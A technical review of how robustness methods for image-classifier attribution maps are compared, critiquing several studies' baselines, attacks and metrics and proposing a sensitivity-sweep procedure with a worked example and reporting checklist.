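Papers that propose a robustness method usually support it with a table comparing several networks under the same attack. Such a table can mislead even if the attack is perfect, because the networks often differ in accuracy, learning rate and other respects unrelated to the method. The 2026 comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues is a good test case because they report enough of their settings to trace where the scores come from.

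### Seven ways to train two networks

They trained a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette under seven conditions. The baseline is ordinary training with a low learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Two conditions use a smooth activation, one from the start of training and the other only after training. Another adds a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient, which they call explicit curvature regularization. The remaining three are adversarial training, sharpness-aware minimisation, and the method they advocate, ordinary training with a much higher learning rate.

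Their argument for a high learning rate starts from the weights. Long steps throw the training process out of sharply curved valleys of the loss, so it can only settle in flatter ones. Flatness in the weights then limits curvature in the input:

$$\lambda_{\max}(G_x) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)}{c} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c\,\eta}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G_\theta$ and $G_x$ approximate the Hessians with respect to the weights and the input, and $c$ depends on the weights and activations. The inequalities hold on average, for a squared loss, near the end of training. If $c$ does not fall, raising the learning rate 100-fold lowers the upper bound on input curvature 100-fold. The curvature itself may not fall, so the argument depends mainly on the experiments.

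The comparison uses the same attack on every network. The table gives validation accuracy and sensitivity, the angular change in the input gradient of the log-probability, averaged over 500 images.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75 | 0.10 | 63 | 0.07 |
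| Smooth activation swapped in afterwards | 10 | 0.00 | 59 | 0.06 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | 68 | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 | 0.30 | 66 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, high learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 |

### A broken network can look perfectly robust

The ResNet-50 with softplus swapped in after training has the best sensitivity score in the table, but its accuracy is no better than chance. It is easy to produce an explanation that hardly changes if the network hardly responds to the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues point this out and report accuracy, the resources needed for training and the number of settings to tune alongside sensitivity.

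They then add up each method's rank in six columns: accuracy and sensitivity on both networks, cost, and settings. The swapped-in activation comes last in both accuracy columns and first in both sensitivity columns. Its total of 19 puts it ahead of ordinary training and sharpness-aware minimisation, both on 20. Adding ranks allows a perfect robustness score to make up for chance-level accuracy, although nobody would choose such a classifier over one that is 77 per cent accurate.

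The winner also depends on which columns the total includes. With all of them, the high learning rate beats the explicit penalty by 10 to 12, but without the columns for training time and settings, the penalty wins by 7 to 8. The penalty makes training about four times slower, which is a good reason to prefer the high learning rate, but that reason is separate from robustness. A safer procedure is to fix the lowest acceptable accuracy before looking at any sensitivity scores, drop the networks that fall below it, and report the rest without a combined rank.

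The transformer results have a less visible problem with the baseline. Five of the seven conditions replace the transformer's usual GELU with ReLU. GELU is a smooth activation, so the row for a smooth activation from the start is the standard transformer. Its sensitivity of 0.07 matches that of the ReLU transformer trained with a high learning rate, so a developer who already uses GELU can't infer from these figures that a higher learning rate would make the maps steadier. The two models differ much more in accuracy, at 73 per cent against 63.

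### Giving credit to the right change

The first and last rows of the table describe the same training procedure with different learning rates, which for ResNet-50 were 0.005 and 0.5. All the alternatives used 0.005.

The explicit penalty reduces sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.11 and adds seven points of accuracy compared with the low-rate baseline. Compared with ordinary training at the high rate, it adds one point of accuracy and has no advantage in sensitivity. A study with only the low-rate baseline would have credited the penalty with a gain that raising the learning rate alone also produces. This should make readers cautious about any robustness method whose baseline had an untuned learning rate.

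The same design also puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. Mehrpanah and colleagues searched for the best strength of each method but kept the learning rate at the baseline value. They chose a low value because several of the methods diverge at higher ones, and they regard it as a fair common reference point. In practice, though, a developer would tune the learning rate for each method. To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the learning rate, an evaluator needs four networks, trained with and without the penalty at both the low and the high rate. The table includes three of them, with sensitivities of 0.61, 0.11 and 0.10, but not the one that combines the penalty with a high learning rate. If that network scored 0.02, the two methods would be worth combining, whereas a score of 0.10 would suggest that they have the same effect. If it could not be trained at a rate of 0.5,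 an intermediate rate would still be informative.

Adversarial training was also at a disadvantage because its training perturbations for ResNet-50 had a radius of only 0.0001 on standardised inputs. If that is a limit on each value, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 0.04, compared with a radius of 1 in the evaluation. It changes a pixel by less than a hundredth of a grey level, so the network hardly trained on adversarial images.

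Yet its sensitivity was only a third of the baseline's. The objective may explain this, because it adds the loss on the perturbed image to the loss on the original. When the two images are nearly identical, the sum is about twice the ordinary loss, and doubling the loss has the same effect on plain gradient descent as doubling the learning rate. Some of the apparent benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from larger steps. Mehrpanah and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but training an ordinary network with a learning rate of 0.01 would test it.

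### Stopping at the same training loss

A network's maps can change throughout training, so the stopping point affects the comparison. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training when the training loss reached a set threshold. They rejected matching by test accuracy because the learning rate affects how well a network generalises. Requiring the same test loss would also have penalised the more accurate methods, and is impossible for networks whose activation is swapped after training.

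Matching by training loss suits the theoretical question of whether a higher learning rate leads to a flatter function at the same fit to the training data. It is less suitable for choosing a method, because two networks with the same training loss can differ in accuracy and confidence on new images. The accuracies of the unswapped ResNet-50 networks range from 75 to 84 per cent. A developer would normally train each network until its validation accuracy stopped improving. The network with the swapped-in activation is also not matched by training loss, because it inherits the baseline's weights and its loss changes after the swap.

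The stopping rule is unlikely to explain the whole effect of the learning rate. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured sensitivity throughout the training of a small three-layer network on MNIST, and higher learning rates gave lower sensitivity long before training ended. Repeating this measurement on the ResNet-50 for all the methods would show whether any of the rankings depend on when training stopped.

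### Spread across images, training runs and datasets

Results vary so much between images that the order of the best methods is uncertain. With 500 images per method, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the high learning rate and the explicit penalty runs from about 0.04 in favour of the high learning rate to 0.02 in favour of the penalty, so Mehrpanah and colleagues are right to give the two the same rank.

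These ranks are based on t-tests between pairs of methods. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so at the 5 per cent level about one pair would differ significantly even if all the methods were equally good. A significant difference can also be too small to matter. On the transformer, the swapped-in activation ranks above the high learning rate with a score of 0.06 against 0.07, a difference of about half a degree.

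A more serious limitation is that the tests treat images as the sample. They can show that one network is steadier than another on new images, but not that its training method would produce the steadier network again from different random starting weights. If retraining changed a network's average sensitivity by 0.05, a comparison of one network per method would have a random error of about 0.07, however many images were tested. Evaluators need several training runs per method and should treat each run as one observation.

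Mehrpanah and colleagues report that their smaller datasets generally follow the same trend. On CIFAR-10, the high learning rate did so, reducing the sensitivity of a ResNet-18 from 0.35 to 0.24. But the explicit penalty, which had almost tied for the best score among working ResNet-50 networks, raised it to 0.57. Adversarial training reduced it more than the high learning rate did, to 0.18. With a small vision transformer on the same dataset, the high learning rate gave the lowest sensitivity of all the methods, at 0.15. These results support the claim that a high learning rate often helps, but not a general ranking of the methods.

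### A curvature penalty, adversarial training and IG-NORM

Unequal accuracy is an even larger problem in the earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 using their penalty on the largest Hessian eigenvalue, adversarial training, and IG-NORM. The table shows the results of the top-k attack on 500 images. The last three columns give the area under the cosine-distance curve, where lower is better. Accuracy is measured on the training data.

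| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hours per epoch | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial training | 82.9 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| IG-NORM | 49.5 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

IG-NORM has by far the steadiest maps, but its network gets about half the training images wrong. Wang and colleagues write that they kept training accuracies the same, but this is not true of IG-NORM. They also found that it converged slowly and depended heavily on the initial weights, so they reported the best result from all their attempts. They don't say how many attempts they made or how they judged which was best. If the results of repeated runs follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best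 of ten is 1.54 better. Choosing the best run favoured a competing method, but it makes the score incomparable with the others. Reporting every run would have been fairer and would have shown readers how often IG-NORM fails.

Low accuracy alone probably does not explain the steady maps. When Wang and colleagues strengthened their own penalty, training accuracy fell from 81 to 62 per cent, and stability did not reliably improve. IG-NORM can also be used without losing much accuracy. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On eight sets of photographs, the model's accuracy was never more than two points below that of ordinary training and was sometimes higher. However, the paper's main results cover accuracy and how well the maps reflect the model's decisions, so they don't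 show whether the maps stay as steady at full accuracy. Testing this would settle most of the dispute over the IG-NORM row.

The row for adversarial training depends just as much on its settings. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with a very small radius. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues tested a released ResNet-50 whose adversarial training allowed each pixel to change by 8. Its cosine-distance area for gradient maps was 0.31, against 0.93 for an ordinary ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training only reduced the area from 0.70 to 0.55. The datasets and networks differ, but the gap is large enough to make the CIFAR-10 result a poor guide to what adversarial training can do. Wang and colleagues did not train an ImageNet network with their own penalty, so there is no direct comparison between that penalty and the stronger version of adversarial training.

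### The same attack for every method, or the strongest attack on each?

Mehrpanah and colleagues attacked every network with identical settings "to ensure a principled and fair comparison". This prevents the evaluator from trying harder against a rival's method. Other researchers can also repeat the test exactly and add a new method to the table without rerunning the old ones.

An attack with the same settings can be stronger against one network than another, especially if one of the methods masks the gradient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences of predictions, warns that researchers have tuned existing attacks and their default settings only against existing defences, so there is a good chance that they will perform badly against a new one. A fixed attack therefore tends to favour the method whose network differs most from those used to develop the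 attack.

This risk is relevant to attributions. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek lists 21 defences and pairs 11 of them with the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, that of Dombrowski and colleagues, or both. These attacks date from 2017 and 2019, before most of the defences existed. The survey lists at most two attacks per defence, so some defences may also have been tested against other attacks.

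The alternative is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the method under test. It comes closer to the worst-case change, but its success depends on the evaluator's skill and effort. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, bypassed 13 published defences of predictions whose evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they concluded that nobody can automate the process. If evaluators can fail this badly when they try to adapt, a table comparing methods under adaptive attacks may partly reflect how hard someone worked to attack each one. Authors also have an incentive to work harder at attacking their competitors' methods than their own.

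Automation has since proved more useful than that conclusion suggests. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) breaks known attacks into reusable parts and searches for the best combination for each defence. On 10 of the 24 defences tested, the search found between 3.0 and 50.8 per cent more inputs that changed the prediction than AutoAttack did, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. Such a search can only combine the parts it is given, but it can apply the same procedure and computing budget to every method. For attributions, the parts could include the surrogate, the step size, the starting point and the measure of change.

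Anyone with the network and the perturbed images can check the results of an adapted attack in minutes, without repeating the search. They can confirm that the perturbations are within the radius, keep the class, and change the maps as much as the author claims, so the difficulty of reproducing adapted attacks is a less serious objection than it seems. However, this check can't show whether the author searched as hard on a network whose maps did not change.

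A claim about the worst case is therefore better based on the strongest attack found for each network, with the result of one fixed attack reported alongside it. To limit the effect of unequal effort, the evaluator should also run every attack designed for one network on all the others, with the same number of trial settings. As with restarts, the evaluator should keep the strongest attack for each image before averaging, which Athalye and colleagues also recommend.

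Even pooling the published averages across attacks can help compare methods. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, integrated gradients is steadier under the targeted attack with adversarial training (0.29) than with the curvature penalty (0.33). Under the top-k attack, the order reverses, with 0.36 for adversarial training and 0.35 for the penalty. Both top-k figures are larger, so they are the better estimates, and the methods barely differ on them. For SmoothGrad, the larger figures are 0.47 with adversarial training and 0.35 with the penalty, so the penalty has a much clearer lead.

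### Comparing networks and comparing explainers

So far, the explainer has stayed the same while the network changed. A developer who can't retrain a network has to compare explainers on that network. If both the explainer and the network change at once, nobody can tell which change made the maps steadier.

The ImageNet results of Wang and colleagues allow both comparisons. The table gives the cosine-distance areas under the top-k attack for the two ResNet-50 networks.

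| Network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

On the ordinary network, switching from the gradient to uniform gradient more than halves the change. Retraining the network and keeping the gradient reduces it slightly more. The explainers' ranking also depends on the network, since integrated gradients moves from third to first. A recommendation such as "use uniform gradient for stable maps" therefore applies only to the kind of network it was tested on.

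The same attack can be stronger against one explainer than another, because each explainer gives it a different gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues used the same 10-step attack for six gradient-based explainers. On the ordinary ResNet-50, it changed the gradient map by 0.61 but gradient times input by only 0.12 and integrated gradients by 0.10. Random perturbations changed the latter two more, by 0.25 and 0.20. Unless the random perturbations were larger than those allowed in the attack, the attack was much too weak for both explainers, and their low scores are little evidence of stability.

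### Choosing neighbours by their logits

A measure that needs no attack would avoid this problem. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, propose one called output similarity-based robustness, or OSR. They argue that existing tests blame explainers for weaknesses of the network, because two images that look alike to a person may be quite different to the model. Their test therefore also requires similar outputs. A neighbour $\tilde x$ of the image $x$ must satisfy

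$$|S_y(x) - S_y(\tilde x)| \le \kappa \quad\text{and}\quad \|x - \tilde x\|_2 \le r,$$

where $S_y$ is the logit of the predicted class and $\kappa$ is the permitted difference. The score is the average Euclidean distance between the maps, $\mathbb{E}\,\|A(x) - A(\tilde x)\|_2$, and a lower score is better.

Kiourti and colleagues produce the neighbours by training a generative adversarial network for each image. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network is trained to distinguish these from real pictures. The real pictures are about 1,500 copies of the one image, so the generator learns to produce variations of it. Extra terms in the generator's loss control the logit and the predicted class. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest x-ray.

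Kiourti and colleagues compared explainers on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the networks' accuracies were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. OSR ranked the explainers in the same order on both networks for all three datasets. An older measure, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, was less consistent. It ranked integrated gradients last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the badly trained one. They take OSR's constant order as evidence that it measures the explainer rather than the network.

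A simpler possible reason for the constant order is that explainers produce scores on very different scales and OSR does not normalise the maps. An explainer that divided all its scores by ten would look ten times as robust. If one explainer always gives much larger scores than another, it will rank lower on almost any network, however stable its pattern is. Repeating the experiment with every map scaled to length one would show how much of the order remains.

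Matching the logits also fails to remove the network's influence. For example, the function $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 at both $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$, which are close together, but its gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the first point and $(0, 1)$ at the second. Both gradients describe the function correctly, yet OSR counts the full distance of 1.41 between them against the explainer. An explainer that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score. Holding the output steady is not new, since the 2019 attack of Dombrowski and colleagues already penalised changes in the output.

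The limit on the logits was also very loose in the experiments. Kiourti and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 5, a large value chosen to cover as many images of the same class as possible. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides the odds in favour of that class by 148. The requirement is therefore only slightly stricter than that of ordinary attacks, which must already leave the predicted class unchanged.

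The printed loss function does not match the definition. It penalises an image when its logit has fallen by less than $\kappa$ and stops once the fall reaches $\kappa$. An image with an unchanged logit gets a penalty of 5, while one whose logit has dropped by 6 gets none. The generated images still stay within the limit in the reported results, so either the code differs from the formula or the other loss terms limit the change in the logits. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the generated images' logits directly.

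OSR still has one clear advantage for comparing explainers on a single network, because it tests every explainer on the same neighbours and doesn't search for neighbours that suit or hurt any of them. However, it estimates the average change over the images the generator produces, and a deliberate attacker could find much larger changes. Reporting the largest change among the same images as well as the average would require no extra explanations, though it would still be a weak lower bound on the worst case.

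## Running and reporting a sensitivity sweep

A robustness ranking can depend on the attack's settings and on the measure of change. If a paper reports only one combination of these, readers cannot tell whether another would have reversed the ranking. A sensitivity sweep repeats the evaluation over a range of settings to show how the scores and the ranking change. Much of the evidence that sweeps are necessary comes from a related problem, measuring faithfulness, which is how well an attribution map reflects what the model uses.

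### Changing the winner of a faithfulness test

To test faithfulness, an evaluator removes pixels from an image, starting with those that score highest in the map, and tracks the model's output for the predicted class. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, varied three settings of this test. They removed pixels in groups of 14, 28 or 56 (112, 224 or 448 on ImageNet), replaced them with Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a blurred version of the image, and either normalised the maps or did not. These choices are all common in the literature, and together they make 18 combinations.

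One comparison covered layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the input gradient and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling. On MNIST, replacing uniform noise with blurring was enough to change which method got the best (lowest) score.

| Explanation | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Input gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They then searched the combinations for the settings that most favoured each explainer over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, they could make any of the three win. On MNIST, they could make either LRP or the input gradient win, but on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet the input gradient always won. Their search maximised the gap between scores rather than the rank, so it may have missed settings in which another explainer comes first.

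Changes in absolute scores are less informative than changes in rank. The settings chosen to favour KernelSHAP on MNIST multiplied all three scores by 0.48, but this drop probably reflects only a shorter curve, because the area under the curve was not divided by the curve's width. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so groups of 28 give a curve with 28 points spanning 27 steps, and groups of 56 give one with 14 points spanning 13 steps. The ratio of the widths, 13/27, is also 0.48.

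As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. For each combination of settings $s$ in a set $S$, the evaluator ranks the $M$ explainers from 0 (lowest score) to $M - 1$, divides by $M$, and averages:

$$\mathrm{MRR}_m = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \frac{R_m(s)}{M}.$$

Averaged over all four datasets, LRP had a rank of 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the input gradient 0.41. The input gradient had ranked best on three of the four datasets under the initial settings, but it had the worst average rank on all four.

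The published ranks need checking before anyone relies on them. LRP's rank on ImageNet appears as 0.26 ± 0.00. If the second number is the spread across settings, as the text indicates, LRP had the same rank every time, and its average could only be 0, 0.33 or 0.67, not 0.26. Wickstrøm and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure depends on which explainers and settings the evaluator includes, and that the computation grows quickly with the number of each.

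They studied only faithfulness and left robustness metrics to future work, so applying their result to attribution attacks is an inference. Averaging over several replacements for a removed pixel makes sense because nobody knows the right one. Averaging a strong attack with weak ones, however, makes the estimate of the worst case worse, because a larger valid change is always a better estimate.

### Evidence from robustness scores

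Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics, including three for robustness. They tested the metrics on nine explainers and three dummy maps, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. The nine explainers and three dummy maps form 66 pairs, so a $\tau$ below 0.9 means that at least four pairs are ordered differently.

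Their results for faithfulness support those of Wickstrøm and colleagues. They replaced removed pixels with black, white, random or uniform values. Of the six faithfulness metrics, only Selectivity kept $\tau$ above 0.85 for every pair of replacements. For two others, $\tau$ sometimes fell below 0.2.

The robustness metrics appear to agree much better, but their agreement gives little reason to think that average-case and worst-case rankings match. The average change and the largest change over random perturbations gave nearly the same rankings, with $\tau$ between 0.88 and 1.0, and Stassin and colleagues suggest that one of the metrics may be redundant. However, they drew only ten perturbations per image, and the largest of ten random changes is not much larger than the average.

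Including a few dummy maps like theirs as controls in a sweep shows how well an uninformative explanation would score. One of their maps was a fixed bright spot in the centre of the picture, which gets a perfect stability score because it never changes. The third robustness metric, the local Lipschitz estimate, ranked an edge detector among the most stable methods, although an edge detector does not use the model.

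Wang and colleagues ran two attacks on their CIFAR-10 networks, and the choice of attack sometimes changed which training method looked more robust. Under the top-k attack, the area under the top-20 intersection curve for gradient maps, where higher is better, was 0.68 with their curvature penalty and 0.43 with adversarial training. Under the targeted attack, the areas were 0.80 and 1.04, so adversarial training looked better. Across four explainers and four measures, the order of the two methods reversed in 5 of 16 cases, including all four for integrated gradients.

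Mehrpanah and colleagues do not run such a test of their claim that trends hold when the attack changes. They vary the learning rate, the $\beta$ of softplus networks, and the activation functions in attention layers, but these are settings of the networks, not the attack.

Their test with random perturbations is the closest they come to a second attack. For gradient maps of the seven ResNet-50 networks, the attack and the random test give similar rankings ($\tau$ = 0.75 after a correction for ties), which gives their claim some support. However, random perturbations beat the attack on four of the seven networks, so the attack may have been too weak to determine the ranking.

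### The area under the curve

Some evaluations already sweep one or two settings. One example is the area that Wang and colleagues report over the logarithm of the radius. If $D(r)$ is the average score at radius $r$, and straight lines join the scores at their four radii, the area is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}D(2) + D(4) + D(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(16).$$

This gives each doubling of the radius equal weight. But Wang and colleagues tabulate only the areas, and readers cannot recover the curves from them. Two invented methods show what the areas alone can hide.

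| Method | $r = 2$ | $r = 4$ | $r = 8$ | $r = 16$ | Area, log scale | Area, linear scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 6.3 |
| Q | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 4.9 |

The two methods have equal areas on a logarithmic scale, although P's maps change less than a third as much as Q's at the smallest radius and more than twice as much at the largest. On a linear scale, Q does clearly better. The area is a reasonable summary if the four scores appear beside it. Readers could also use the scores to spot an attack that fails at large radii, which the area can hide.

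In the SAFARI paper, Huang and colleagues swept the settings of their genetic algorithm to find where the search levelled off. This is a good way to choose a budget, but the search may level off much later for one explainer or network than for another, so each one needs its own check.

### AutoAttack and what an equivalent would need

AutoAttack is a standard attack for testing the robustness of predictions. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks that fail in different ways. Two are forms of projected gradient ascent that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models without tuning it for each one. For all but one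 model, they found lower robustness than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

The papers on attribution robustness discussed so far share no such standard. Building one would take at least the following parts:

- several sources of gradient, such as softplus surrogates with different $\beta$ and finite differences
- an objective for each common measure of change, with maps normalised where the measure ignores their length
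- random starting points and automatic step sizes
- a search without gradients, such as a genetic algorithm
- one scoring routine that checks the predicted class and measures the change on the original network

The explanation version would also take more computation. AutoAttack can drop an image as soon as one attack changes the model's prediction. An attribution map changes by degrees, so every attack has to run on every image unless the evaluator sets a threshold for a harmful change. Researchers would also need to test the ensemble on many published methods, as they did with AutoAttack, before a low score could count as strong evidence of robustness.

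### A procedure for a sweep

Until there is such a standard, an evaluator can use the following procedure.

1. Before running any attack, write down the networks, the output and explainer, the norm and radii, the input scale, the condition on the prediction, the main measure of change and the test images.
2. Measure the effect of random perturbations at each radius, and the difference between maps of different images with the same predicted class. These two figures help to show whether an attack has failed.
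3. On a small pilot set of images, vary $\beta$, the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. Do this separately for each network.
4. Run the strongest combination for each network on all the test images, at every radius.
5. Score every perturbation on the original network, and discard those that change the predicted class.
6. For each image and radius, keep the largest change found by any attack.
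7. Plot the average change against the radius, with one curve per method. Give intervals for the differences between methods and state where the ranking changes.

In symbols, the score kept in step 6 for image $x_i$ is

$$\hat D_i(r) = \max_{s,\; r' \le r} D\big(A(x_i),\, A(x_i + \delta_{i,s,r'})\big),$$

where $s$ runs over the attack settings and $r'$ over the tested radii. The maximum can also include random and transferred perturbations.

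The settings in step 1 define the question, and those in step 3 determine how well the evaluator answers it. If several radii or measures are reasonable, the evaluator should report the result for each one separately. The evaluator could also summarize these results with a Mean Resilience Rank, but the rank should not include weaker attacks.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator compares ReLU networks trained with three robustness methods, A, B and C. The default attack uses a softplus surrogate with $\beta = 30$, 200 steps and one random start. Its step size is 2.5 times the radius divided by the number of steps, so it changes with both. The scores below are invented and give the average angular change on the pilot images at a radius of 4/255. Rows two to six each change one setting of the default attack.

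| Attack | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| $\beta = 10$ | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| $\beta = 100$ | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 50 steps | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 5 starts | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Strongest combination | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Under the default attack, B looks the most robust. Changing one setting at a time casts doubt on this, because more steps raise B's score by half but hardly change the others. The strongest combination of settings uses 1,000 steps and five starts for every network, but a different $\beta$ for each (30 for A, 10 for B and 100 for C). Under this attack, B's score more than doubles and B becomes the least robust.

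Over the seven rows, the Mean Resilience Rank is 0.14 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.62 for A, where lower is better. B ranks first because it wins under most of the weak attacks, and a method that masks its gradient would benefit in the same way.

The evaluator then runs the strongest combination on the test images at all four radii and keeps the largest change for each image.

| Radius (of 255) | A | B | C |
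|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

B has the steadiest maps at radii of 1 and 2, and the least steady at 4 and 8. Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings at 2 and 4 is −0.33, because B drops below both A and C. With only three methods, $\tau$ can take only four values, so it is clearer to name the pairs that swapped. For ten methods or more, $\tau$ is a convenient summary. The evaluator can report that C withstood the attacks better than A at every radius, and that B's rank depends on which perturbation sizes matter.

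### Intervals over paired images

Some images have fragile maps on every network. Comparing the networks image by image removes much of this shared variation. For methods A and B, let $d_i$ be the difference in score on image $i$. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the average difference over $n$ images is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. If the scores on each network have a standard deviation of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.6 between networks, $s_d$ is 0.27. With 100 images, the interval extends 0.05 either side of the average. At a radius of 4, B's maps change by 0.08 more than A's, so the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.13.

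If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the interval would extend 0.083 on either side of the estimate and just include zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues used two-sample t-tests, which don't use pairing. If they attacked the same 500 images on every network, a paired test could have separated some methods they ranked as equal.

The interval covers only the choice of images, not the attack's shortfall or the variation between training runs.

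### The cost, and how to cut it

Cost is the most serious practical objection to a sweep. Testing every combination of 3 values of $\beta$, 4 radii, 3 step counts and 5 restarts takes

$$3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 5 = 180$$

attacks per input. With 50, 200 and 1,000 steps, that is 75,000 steps per image for each network. If one processor completes 300 steps a second, three networks and 500 images take more than four days. With integrated gradients at 50 points, the same sweep would take about seven months.

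Varying one setting at a time takes much less compute. The default attack, two other values of $\beta$, three other radii, two other step counts and four more starts make 12 attacks. Running the strongest combination from five starts at each of four radii adds 20, for a total of 32 attacks instead of 180. The saving in time is smaller because the last 20 attacks are long, but the total falls from 75,000 steps to 23,050.

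This shortcut can miss settings that work only together. A surrogate with a large $\beta$ follows the original network closely but has a weak gradient, so it may look useless after 200 steps and become the strongest after 1,000. To check for this, the evaluator can run all 180 attacks on ten images. If the full set produces much larger changes than the strongest combination did, the shortcut has failed for that network.

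Using fewer test images also reduces computing time. In the worked example, 100 images were enough to distinguish the methods at a radius of 4. With 50 pilot images for the first 12 attacks, 10 for the full check and 100 for the final attacks, each network needs 2.9 million steps, and all three networks take about eight hours instead of four days.

Some explainers will be too slow even for the faster sweep. Stassin and colleagues report that the average-change metric took about 22 hours for Poly-CAM, with five jobs running in parallel. That run needed 20,000 perturbed maps, ten for each of 2,000 images, and the last stage of the faster sweep needs as many for a single image. For such explainers, the evaluator can use fewer steps, images and radii, and claim only a lower bound.

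### Choosing settings after seeing the results

A sweep produces many numbers, and an author could report only those that favour a new method. Wickstrøm and colleagues show how easy this is when several settings are equally acceptable. The same risk applies to the radius, the measure of change, the value of $k$ and the choice of images, so the evaluator should choose these before seeing any scores. If the planned measure proves unsuitable, the evaluator can add another and label it unplanned, but should still report the first.

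Attack settings are different because an evaluator can look at the results and then change $\beta$ to strengthen the attack without invalidating the lower bound. Randomised explanations still need a final measurement with fresh noise.

A comparison can still be unfair if more effort goes into searching for settings on one network than on another. To reduce this risk, an author can try the same number of settings on each network, publish the score from every setting, and release the networks so that other researchers can continue the search.

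### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies. It covers the number of samples, random seeds, uncertainty and at least one stability metric, but not the settings of the search used to compute that metric. One of their two example reports gives a maximum sensitivity of 0.18 at a radius of 0.02 without stating the norm or the search method, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.18 came from ten random perturbations or a long attack. The table below lists what a robustness evaluation should add to the checklist, with entries from the worked example.

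| Item | What to report | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Network, accuracy, output explained, explainer and its settings | Three ReLU networks; logit of the predicted class; input gradient |
| Permitted perturbations | Norm, radii, input scale, condition on the prediction | Maximum norm; 1, 2, 4 and 8 of 255; same class |
| Measure | Distance, normalisation, treatment of signs, date of choice | Angular measure on signed maps; chosen before the attacks |
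| Attack gradient | Source and its settings | Softplus surrogate; $\beta$ of 10, 30 and 100 |
| Search | Steps, step type and size, starts, penalty weight | 50 to 1,000 signed steps; 2.5 × radius ÷ steps; up to 5 random starts; no penalty |
| Scoring | Network used for the final maps, share of perturbations discarded | Original ReLU network |
| Checks | Random baseline, scores against steps, full set of attacks on a few images | All 180 attacks on ten images |
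| Scores | Largest change per image, averaged, at every radius | Four scores per method |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals, number of images and training runs | 100 images; one run per method |
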